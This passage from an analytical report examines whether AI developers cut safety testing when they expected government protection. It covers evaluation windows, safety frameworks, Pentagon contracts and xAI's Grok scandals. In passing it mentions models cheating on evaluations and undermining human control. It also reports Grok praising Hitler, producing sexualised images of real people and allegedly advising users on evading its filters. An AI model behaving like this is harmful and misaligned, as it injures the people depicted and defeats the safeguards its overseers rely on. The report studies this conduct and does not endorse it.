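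The last check is whether bad results could still have stopped a launch. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before release. It gave preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days before release and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. That is enough time to postpone a launch, but probably not enough to retrain a model. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o is better evidence than the time left before release, because it committed the company in advance to an alternative. Early access also lets developers fix problems before anyone uses the model. According to eWeek, findings from the UK institute's earlier tests led Anthropic to change its defences.

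Automation therefore explains at most part of the cut in testing time. It is a good reason to spend fewer days on tests a computer can run and score, but not to give people less time to design new experiments or work out whether a model cheated.

### Gaps and biases in the figures

The dates when outside testers get access to a model are rarely public. Miclchen left out every model whose developer had disclosed outside testing but not its length, so the table may not represent the industry. The table also excludes developers' own testing, which could be much longer or shorter. OpenAI, for example, might give METR a model late after testing it internally for months.

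Even a published date can be ambiguous, because an evaluator may get access on a Friday and start work on Monday, or receive a better version halfway through and have to repeat everything. Anthropic described the UK institute's work on Sonnet 4.5 as a "very rapid turnaround" at short notice. The seven days in the table are counted from the calendar, and according to a paper that miclchen cites, the institute and Apollo each had less than a week to evaluate the model.

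Newspaper reports are also biased, because employees who are content with their deadlines seldom call a journalist. If a company's testing periods vary randomly between one and five weeks, with no trend, and staff complain only about the one-week tests, readers will hear only about those. If the company also starts to release models more often, there will be more one-week tests to report each year, and testing periods will seem to be getting shorter.

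Evaluators who work with a developer face the opposite pressure. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

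### Rival launches and political news

If OpenAI had tested less because it expected state protection, the cuts should have followed some sign of that protection. But the sharpest documented fall in testing time came in 2024, before Trump's election, his order revoking Biden's AI policies and the Stargate announcement. GPT-4o's tests took one week that spring, when President Biden was saying that Congress needed to pass new AI laws, and METR had access to o1-preview for nine days that September. OpenAI's leaders could already have believed in 2024 that the state would protect them, but there was no obvious news to prompt that belief.

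METR's access to OpenAI's models also did not shrink, on average, after January 2025. It had 15 and 9 days for the two models from September 2024, an average of 12. For the four OpenAI models from 2025 in the table, it had 7, at least 15, 28 and 15 days, an average of at least 16. This comparison is crude because it covers only a few models, which differ in size and novelty, and access for one outside evaluator is a small part of a company's precautions. Still, if OpenAI had become careless once it had a friendly president, we would expect the number of days to have fallen.

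Competition fits GPT-4.5 better, which had the shortest testing period of these models. OpenAI released it ten days after xAI's Grok 3 and three days after Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But o3 came out eleven days after Meta's Llama 4, and METR had at least twice as long to test it as GPT-4.5. Closeness to a rival's launch is also weak evidence of competitive pressure, because such launches are so common. About 85% of the dates between 20 January and 22 May 2025 fell within two weeks of Llama 4 or one of the five rival launches in the earlier timeline, so a testing period that OpenAI shortened for another reason would probably have fallen near a launch too.

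The shortest testing period in the table for an Anthropic model was the three working days the UK institute had with Opus 4.6, eight weeks after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. That order might have made developers feel safer from regulators. But Opus 4.6 also came only ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and Anthropic may have thought a second model in the series needed less outside scrutiny. If the company had become less careful in general, it would also have had little reason to give Apollo a version 12 days before release.

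A political explanation is most plausible for Google's late model card. The company had made some of its promises to the Biden administration, and by March 2025 the new president had dropped his predecessor's approach to AI safety. Google may have concluded that nobody in Washington would mind if the card was late. However, the promises were voluntary, so Google faced no penalty for breaking them even before the election, and a company that wanted its new model out quickly would have had the same reason under either president to release the model first and write the card afterwards.

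## Safety conduct after the July 2025 defence contracts

On 14 July 2025 the US Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. A contract is a firmer tie to the government than a president's goodwill. It also has a date, so it allows a rough version of the before-and-after comparison that Gropp and colleagues made with German savings banks. If the agreements led developers to count on the state, the developers should have taken less care afterwards. At Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of the visible changes in the next six months went the other way, although the comparison is too weak to rule out an effect. (xAI is a harder case, because its founder was also a political ally of the president.)

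### What the Pentagon agreed to buy

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded the contracts. CDAO (2025) said it wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, for combat, intelligence and office work. OpenAI received its award on 16 June, a month before the others. OpenAI (2025) described a pilot project on cyber defence and administrative tasks, such as improving health care for service members. Anthropic planned to build prototypes with the department's data and to help its experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

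All four companies signed a prototype other transaction agreement, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a binding but flexible way to fund research and prototypes without some of the usual procurement rules. The $200 million was a ceiling, and the department committed only 1% of it, $1,999,998, to OpenAI at signing, according to HigherGov's database entry for the contract, *HQ08832590012*. That is about 80 minutes of revenue at the $13 billion a year that the press reported for OpenAI. HigherGov's entries *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590013* give the same figure for Anthropic and Google. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) also gives it for AIQ Phase, a San Francisco company that was presumably xAI's contracting arm, since its agreement has the next number in the series.

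Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted OpenAI's one-year timetable with other Pentagon computing contracts, some of which spread a huge announced sum over a decade. But the Pentagon later gave OpenAI a second year, and by 31 March 2026 it had raised the recorded value of the award by one dollar. The entries for Anthropic and Google date from August 2025, so they don't show whether the Pentagon later added money to those awards.

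None of the Pentagon's notices mentions a cap on liability, compensation for victims or a bailout. Each notice is only a paragraph long, though, and the agreements themselves may include such terms. The awards did not guarantee later work. DW reported that the Pentagon made new deals in 2026 that left out Anthropic, after a dispute between the two over limits on military use.

An executive could still take the award as a sign that the government considered the company important, which is Trout's second condition for charity hazard. But the department bought from four rival companies on the same terms, so it could more easily do without any one of them. Sacks made the same point about the whole industry when he ruled out a bailout that November.

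### Military-use rules and safety precautions

Commentary on these contracts often confuses usage policies with safety conduct. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, while safety conduct covers the developer's precautions against accidents and misuse. Three large developers loosened their rules on military use in the eighteen months before the contracts, and critics took this as a sign that developers were becoming less cautious in general.

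On 10 January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy and dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new policy still barred customers from using its models to develop weapons or injure people. A spokesman said the company wanted clearer rules and the freedom to discuss some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

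Meta's standard terms for its Llama models also barred military use. On 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election, Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors.

Google's rule went back to Project Maven, in which it used machine learning to label objects in drone footage for the Pentagon. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and Google did not seek a follow-on contract (Trope, 2026, *When Deft Hands Are Needed*). In 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised that Google would not use AI for weapons or surveillance. Google removed that promise on 4 February 2025, a few weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration, and its blog post on the new principles did not mention the removal, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Markey complained in a letter published by his office that the replacement language was vague.

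These changes show that the companies wanted defence customers, or at least the option of having them. They are weak evidence about precautions, because a company gains revenue by selling to the military whether or not it expects the state to cover its losses. OpenAI and Meta also made their changes while Biden was president, before any company could know who would succeed him.

Google's case is the most useful because the company loosened its usage rules and strengthened its safety precautions on the same day. The blog post that rewrote the principles, Google's *Responsible AI*, also announced a longer safety framework, with new security recommendations, a procedure for applying safeguards before release, and a section on models that might deliberately undermine human control. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a move to stronger security.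 Even allowing for the revision's clause about rivals, anyone who judged Google's safety precautions by its weapons pledge would have got the overall direction wrong.

Restrictions on military use are arguably also safety measures, because a ban on using an unreliable model to fire weapons is a precaution against accidents. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new wording put legality ahead of safety, and that language models make too many errors for warfare. In its lawsuit against the government, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic similarly says it forbids lethal autonomous warfare partly because it has never tested Claude for that purpose and doubts the model would be reliable.

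The objection holds for military uses where a model's mistake could kill someone, but it matters much less for others, such as paperwork or the analysis of intelligence reports. Anthropic already had looser rules for such work. Its complaint describes government versions of Claude that refuse fewer requests than the civilian ones, and an addendum that lets agencies analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence. Anthropic says it tests these versions rigorously, but it has an interest in saying so because it is suing to defend its reputation. Letting an agency analyse more documents doesn't change how carefully Anthropic checks whether the public version of Claude could help someone make a pathogen.

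### Six months on either side

The table leaves out usage policies. The figures for METR, the outside evaluator, are days of access before release.

| Developer | Mid-January to mid-July 2025 | Mid-July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 (22 May) | Kept them for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Stricter before the contracts, steady afterwards |
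| OpenAI | Loosened many procedures in its framework (15 April); gave METR 7 days with GPT-4.5 and at least 15 with o3 | Treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology (17 July); gave METR 28 days with GPT-5 and 15 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Looser on paper before, stricter in practice afterwards |
| Google | Expanded its framework (4 February); published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after release | Expanded its framework again (22 September) | Mostly stricter rules in both periods, with exceptions |

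#### Anthropic and OpenAI

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards in Anthropic's framework. It includes tighter security against model theft and filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require these safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution.

OpenAI made a similar choice eight weeks later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and complete tasks by itself. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as High and added the heavier safeguards its framework had required at that level since April.

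Anthropic adopted new safeguards before its defence contract, and OpenAI did so after its own. Both were applying existing rules to more capable models, so the safeguards don't prove that either company had become more careful. The decisions are still informative because the evidence on whether the models needed the safeguards was ambiguous. A developer that expected the state to absorb its losses could have decided they weren't needed, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong.

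OpenAI announced its decision three days after the Pentagon's July announcement. Safeguards of this kind take longer than that to build, so the Pentagon's announcement came too late to have caused the decision. Even OpenAI's own award, in June, came only a month before it.

#### Google's September framework

The September revision gives more to compare, because the old and new texts are both public:

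| Provision | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, faster AI research; an exploratory section on deception | Adds harmful manipulation | Stricter |
| When to assess a model | "Regularly", for the most powerful models | At the first external release of each new frontier model, and again after a material gain in ability | Stricter |
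| Models that could greatly speed up AI research | Review of safeguards before general release | Safeguards also required for large-scale use inside Google | Stricter |
| Rivals' conduct in general | Google may not follow the framework if others don't adopt similar rules | Google drops this sentence, but still says some safeguards help society only if every developer adopts them | Stricter |
| Rivals' conduct for a given model | Google may adjust its security if similar models are widely available and have done no demonstrable harm | Google may also count rivals' weak safeguards when it decides whether a release is acceptable | Looser |

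Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) tied its final safety review to general availability, a term that excluded releases with significant restrictions on users. Version 3.0 (2025) calls for a risk assessment at the first external release. That would make it harder for Google to justify another late model card by calling the release a preview, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

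Google's passage on rivals' safeguards follows the same reasoning as OpenAI's rival-release clause. OpenAI made it a condition that its own safeguards remain better than the rival's, whereas Google only gives an example in which its safeguards are still better.

iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports Google DeepMind's claim that it had gone beyond exploratory measures on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This is only partly right. The safeguards for internal use are new, but Google still calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory and does not say what level of that risk it would accept.

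Google added manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Both companies were operating under the same US president and, by September, had the same kind of defence contract, so neither factor explains the difference between them. European rules better explain Google's addition. The EU's July 2025 code of practice, which Google had agreed to sign, covers "harmful manipulation" and calls for developers to set criteria for acceptable risk. The new version of Google's framework contains both.

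Google has revised its Frontier Safety Framework every seven to nine months, so the defence contracts are not needed to explain the timing of the revisions after July 2025. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, dates the four versions to May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. It describes the April 2026 version as an improvement overall, but with a thin section on governance and limited outside accountability.

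### Why the test is weak

The German savings-bank study had 877 unaffected banks for comparison. The defence contracts leave almost no control group, because the Pentagon signed four of the leading American developers within a month, at the same price. OpenAI received its award four weeks before the other three, so in principle they could serve as its control group for that period, but four weeks is too short to see changes in rules that take months to write.

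Meta is a poor control for these companies, though it is the obvious American choice. It had sought defence users since November 2024, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* lists it among the companies that made new deals with federal agencies in 2025. Meta also let outsiders download its Llama models, so some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI apply on their own servers would not have worked for it. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek had no Pentagon contract, but it answers to a different government and follows different laws.

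A researcher could instead check whether the companies with the most to gain changed the most, as Gropp and colleagues did with the riskier savings banks. The $200 million contract ceiling equalled 8% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2025, about 1.5% of a year's revenue for OpenAI, and far less for Google. Any effect should therefore have been strongest at Anthropic, which kept its ASL-3 safeguards. This counts slightly against moral hazard, but one company's conduct can't establish a pattern.

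#### Adjusting before the award

The companies may also have changed their conduct before July 2025. The department chose them through a competition, so each knew it might win. All three also had older ties to the defence agencies. In its complaint, Anthropic says that partners began putting Claude on classified systems in 2024. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, cites earlier work for the Navy and Air Force and an existing Top Secret authorisation. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), the government had approved Microsoft's OpenAI-based services for its most secret work months before OpenAI's own award.

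If the companies already expected protection by early 2025, the comparison would miss the effect, because their conduct would have slipped before or during the first six months. OpenAI's April revision could be an example. But a company hoping for a contract might also tighten its safeguards to look trustworthy. In its July announcement, Anthropic cited its safety testing and strict usage policies as reasons why Claude suited national security work. If Anthropic had tightened its safeguards with a contract in mind, the ASL-3 decision in May would be partly a result of the coming contract, and a sign that defence work encourages caution.

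#### Scrutiny and something to lose

A contract can also encourage caution after it is awarded. Trope explains that ordinary procurement rules require officials to record a contractor's performance at least once a year and consult the record before choosing suppliers. These rules may not apply in full to prototype agreements, but a supplier that embarrassed the Pentagon would still be unlikely to win the next order. Much future business was at stake, as the department was seeking billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems, according to Washington Technology. The prospect of these orders works like charter value, and the annual review is similar to an insurer's monitoring.

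Still, Pentagon officials mostly judge how well a product works for the Pentagon, so misuse of the public version of the same model might not appear in the performance record. The threat of losing business is also less severe than it sounds. Google won further defence and intelligence contracts within three years of leaving Project Maven, including part of a large CIA cloud contract. Anthropic lost the department's business in 2026 because officials considered its restrictions too strict, which gives other suppliers little reason to be more cautious.

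#### How large an effect would have to be

The contract money alone should have had almost no effect on testing time. In the earlier testing model, a developer with a charter value of $10 billion that faces a $50 billion accident loss tests for 9.0 weeks. Adding the full $200 million to its charter value, as if it were all profit, lengthens testing by less than three hours.

A change in what the developer expects from the state would matter more. If the contract convinced the developer that the government would absorb a tenth of the accident loss, it would cut testing by about three days. That would be moral hazard, but it would not be detectable in the published figures. The six dated access periods for Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2025 range from 7 to 28 days, with a standard deviation of about eight. With that much variation, a researcher would need roughly 100 models from before the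 contracts and another 100 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-day change.

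## xAI before, during and after its founder's alliance with the president

The defence contracts left almost no control group, but researchers can compare xAI's conduct over time, because its standing with the White House changed several times in two years while its founder stayed in charge. If expecting state protection made xAI less careful, its precautions should have been stronger before its founder's alliance with the president and during their quarrel than while the two were allied. But they look weak in every phase. They improved slightly near the end of the quarrel, probably for other reasons.

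### From neutrality to alliance, quarrel and truce

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In March 2024 he told his followers that he would not donate to either presidential candidate, and on 13 July he endorsed Trump, according to Fortune (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Vance brokered a truce between Trump and Musk* (2025) puts Musk's spending on Republican candidates in that election at more than $288 million. After the inauguration Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut staff and spending across federal agencies.

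Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and within days was attacking the president's tax bill. On 5 June Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Ma (2025) reported in *‘For Charlie’ — Trump and Elon Musk reunite at Kirk’s memorial service* that the two men met again in public at a memorial service on 21 September. Cai (2025) reported in *Elon Musk back in Trump’s good graces after summer spat* that Trump called the relationship "good" a month later.

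| Phase | Musk and Trump | xAI's safety conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alliance, to 12 July 2024 | Musk says he will fund neither candidate | xAI markets its chatbot, Grok, as willing to answer questions that others reject; it also promises to publish a safety framework |
| Alliance, 13 July 2024 to early June 2025 | Musk funds Republicans, then cuts spending for the new government | xAI publishes a draft framework (10 February) and misses its deadline for the final one (10 May) |
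| Quarrel, early June to 20 September 2025 | Trump threatens Musk's contracts; Musk announces a rival party | Grok praises Hitler; xAI releases Grok 4 without a system card (9 July), then publishes its framework (20 August) |
| Reconciliation, from 21 September 2025 | Musk returns to the White House and to Republican fundraising | xAI gives all users image tools (December), and Grok produces sexualised images on a vast scale |

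### A draft framework, a missed deadline and Grok 4

Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). xAI was one of them, and it made the commitment two months before Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president.

The draft that xAI (2025) published the following February committed the company to little. It applied only to "future models not currently in development", which exempted Grok 3, released a week later. It had blanks instead of firm limits, with examples beside them. Some of the examples were strict. One was a maximum score of 65% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, on which GPT-4 already scored 82%. A capable model could probably stay under that limit only by refusing to answer.

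xAI said it would update the draft within three months. The deadline passed on 10 May 2025 without a final version, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. Musk was still working for the government. Çelebi also mentions a recent report that Grok would remove the clothing from photographs of women if users asked. This was seven months before the scandal over the same behaviour.

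The events of July fell in the middle of the quarrel. In late June Musk complained that Grok was too "woke", and on 4 July he announced an improved version, according to eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*. xAI now instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days it was posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI blamed a different set of instructions, according to Willison (2025). Willison also reports that the programmer Ian Bicking doubted a small change of instructions could push other companies' models that far. If he was right, xAI had taken less care over the model itself than those companies had over theirs.

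xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that it had no system card. Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that there was no documentation of any safety testing, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*. Samuel Marks of Anthropic conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own, but said that they at least tested their models before release and wrote up the results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called it "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, as Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports. Barak and Marks worked for competitors and Hendrycks for xAI, so none of the three was neutral.

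#### The August framework

On 20 August, xAI (2025) replaced the draft, more than three months late. It also published a model card for Grok 4, six weeks after the model's release. The new framework covers models already in use and describes filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. To be released, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure.

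xAI's August framework added a few real duties but weakened other commitments. It dropped the example limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, and it sets no threshold for cyberattacks. In February xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" the police if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, and that it would shut down a system if leaving it on materially and unjustifiably raised the danger. In August it wrote that it "may" do these things. Under the February draft, safeguards were adequate only if a model's scores stayed within the limits, whereas the August version says that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on the scores.

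### The image scandal and the official response

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images. Users of X, Musk's social network, could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*. Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors.

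Within days, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation on 12 January. xAI limited the image tools to paying users. Also on 12 January, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced at a SpaceX site in Texas that Grok would soon run inside the Pentagon's network (Toropin and Klepper, 2026, *Pentagon embraces Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) described the visit as fresh evidence that Musk was back in favour.

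The Pentagon went further in February and agreed to use Grok in classified systems. A defence official confirmed the agreement to Axios, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems* (Abdullahi, 2026). Senator Ossoff's office (2026) had asked Hegseth in a letter what the department had done to prevent similar incidents in its own use of Grok. In March Senator Warren's office (2026) published a longer letter citing press reports that the National Security Agency had found security problems in Grok that other models did not have. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI had reportedly circulated warnings about Grok and then resigned, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

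The Pentagon's decisions were a sign that a developer could go through a scandal without losing federal business. But xAI had already released the image tools by then, so the decisions can't explain why it released them with so few limits. At most they could have affected what xAI expected later.

American states took longer to act, but several had sued by late 2026. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws on 23 November (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). New Mexico followed on 1 December, asking for $5,000 per wilful violation (News, 2026, *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material*). Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* also lists a suit by the city of Baltimore and an investigation by California's attorney general. Trump's December 2025 order targeted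 state AI laws, so it gave xAI little protection against suits under ordinary consumer law.

The federal government may have offered xAI more protection abroad. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes intense American pressure on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the act. She found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the act without mentioning Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". If the pressure worked, xAI would benefit from lenient enforcement without any change in American law. In December 2026, however, the European Commission was still investigating X, and the EU had just brought into force a separate ban on AI tools that undress people.

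#### The merger with SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. The merger had opposing effects on xAI's incentive to prevent accidents. Victims of an accident could now hope to recover money from a much larger company, so xAI was less likely to be judgment-proof. But xAI also became part of a business that the government would struggle to replace. In June 2025, SpaceX had the only working American spacecraft that could take astronauts to the International Space Station.

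The company says it now uses automated filters on requests and images, and it has sued a user who made sexual images of real people. Virginia alleges that people can still get around the filters, and that Grok has sometimes given them instructions for doing so. The two states' complaints also cite a rise in reported incidents of child abuse material between December 2025 and June 2026. The rise may partly reflect more people looking for it, so it is weak evidence that the merger made xAI less careful.

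### Three explanations for xAI's record

The argument that political protection caused xAI's conduct rests mainly on the order of events. xAI published a safety framework while Musk was out of favour with the president, and three months after the two men reconciled, it gave everyone a tool that would undress strangers in photos.

However, the weakness was older than the reconciliation. Grok was already removing clothes from photographs in May 2025, and the main change in December was that many more people could use it to do so. Loose limits were part of the product from the start. Rankin quotes xAI's marketing from 2023, before Musk had backed a candidate, which promised that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". That promise concerned tone more than catastrophic risk, and there is little other evidence of the company's practice before the alliance.

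The third explanation is that xAI was catching up with rivals. Virginia's complaint calls Grok a "lagging product" and alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to win tens of millions of users. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk and his staff emphasized its 25.4% score on a difficult academic test, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. A company rushing to show such a result might well put off writing a system card.

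But haste explains only some of xAI's conduct. The looser image rules saved little time, and if Virginia is right, xAI adopted them to attract customers. That motive is commercial, but it differs from the pressure to release first. A company with few users may also gain more than a market leader from serving people whose requests other chatbots refuse.

Precautions that cost money without delaying a release are a better test, because being in a hurry is no reason to neglect them. The states allege that xAI cut the team testing Grok's safeguards to two or three people. Oregon adds that fewer than 13,500 of the company's more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation were usable at first, because the others lacked basic details such as a location. Including a location would not delay a launch. If these claims are true, xAI put little effort into safety even where speed was not at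 stake. Its safety practice may always have been weak, or it may have expected officials to be lenient. But both states' attorneys general are Democrats suing a prominent Republican donor, and no court has tested their claims.

Long-standing weakness therefore explains the most, and the effort to catch up probably made it worse. Expected protection may also have played a part. A comparison within one company can't rule that out, because it detects only the effect of a change. If Musk had believed since 2023 that no government would seriously punish his companies, xAI would have been careless in every phase and the comparison would show no effect.

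### Whether the quarrel made xAI more careful

xAI's conduct did not improve at first. The offensive posts and the release of Grok 4 came about five weeks into the quarrel, at one of its most bitter stages. By 15 July the company had added simple keyword filters for some dangerous subjects, according to a dated update to *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. The author found that they did not stop the methods the post described. The framework and the model card followed in August.

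xAI may have taken these steps because it lost political protection, but they also followed a missed deadline and weeks of public criticism. OpenAI added safeguards against biological weapons in July and Google expanded its framework in September, though neither had quarrelled with the president. There is therefore little reason to attribute xAI's steps to the quarrel.

The quarrel was also a poor test, because it lasted only 15 weeks and xAI had reasons to think it would end. The White House chief of staff and Vice President Vance were privately trying to calm Musk from June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Musk gave $15 million to Republican groups on 27 June, during a lull in the quarrel. On 14 July the Pentagon included xAI in its defence contracts, less than six weeks after Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts. German savings banks, by contrast, lost their guarantee permanently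 and knew the date four years ahead.

The earlier testing model suggests that the effect might be small. Suppose that during the alliance xAI expected the state to absorb half of a $50 billion loss, and so tested for 4.6 weeks. If, after the falling-out, it saw an 80% chance that the two men would reconcile before any claim fell due, the share it expected the state to absorb would drop only to 40%. It would then test for 5.5 weeks, about six days longer. Nobody could detect that from outside, because the published access periods for outside evaluators don't include one for Grok 4. Trump's threat to the contracts might also have cancelled the effect by lowering xAI's charter value.

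xAI had probably also finished most of its work on Grok 4 before the quarrel began. And the cost of a failure can arrive long after the decision that caused it. Virginia sued in November 2026 over images from the previous winter, and by then voters had handed both chambers of Congress to the Democrats. When xAI decided how carefully to test a model in July 2025, it had less reason to care whether Musk and Trump were on speaking terms that month than who would hold office when the claims came in.

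## Anthropic's dropped pause commitment and its break with the Pentagon

Elon Musk's quarrel with the president ended within months, and the Pentagon hired xAI while it was still going on. Anthropic fared worse in its own quarrel in 2026, when the administration expelled it from military work and kept its rivals. This is the closest parallel in AI to Germany's withdrawal of its guarantee for savings banks. If Anthropic had been counting on state support, it should have become more careful afterwards. Yet in the same week it loosened the central promise in its safety framework, which was to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. The dates suggest that Anthropic had prepared this change well before the break, in which case it was not responding to the break.

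### What the Pentagon wanted

The Defense Department wanted the right to "all lawful use" of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the company to drop both limits.

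The department relied heavily on Claude at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* cites a Bloomberg report that Claude was the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud. American forces reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a Romanian summary of press reports.

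Officials have described Anthropic's limits more broadly than the company does, which names only autonomous weapons and surveillance. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he was right, the two sides disagreed about much more than the two limits Anthropic names, but he was defending the department's decision on television.

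### The week of 27 February

On 27 February, President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026) records. Taken literally, this would have stopped any cloud company with a military contract from serving Anthropic.

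Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose such a broad ban and that it would go to court. It added that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two limits.

On 3 March, Hegseth signed a formal determination that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in the department's work. Anthropic received its letter on 4 March. The next day, its chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. No American company had publicly received this label before, according to CTV News' *Anthropic vows court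 fight in Pentagon row*.

Within a week, the threat had shrunk from a near-boycott to the loss of one large customer and its contractors' defence work. Trump had also banned Claude across the government, and some civilian agencies stopped using it before a federal judge blocked the ban.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in the same few days. The contract includes nearly the same phrase that Anthropic had refused. It lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to the law and to established safety and oversight protocols, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

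OpenAI nevertheless claims to have kept three limits. The military may not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. To enforce these limits, OpenAI provides the models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software on them. It doesn't supply versions without safeguards or install models on devices such as drones. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* quotes OpenAI's claim that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer and told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label.

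On paper, the two companies therefore ruled out much the same things. They disagreed more about who should make the final decision. In principles published in July, OpenAI wrote that companies should help inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

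This dispute was about usage rules, so neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's refusal is evidence of a change in the company's level of care.

### Two courts and two laws

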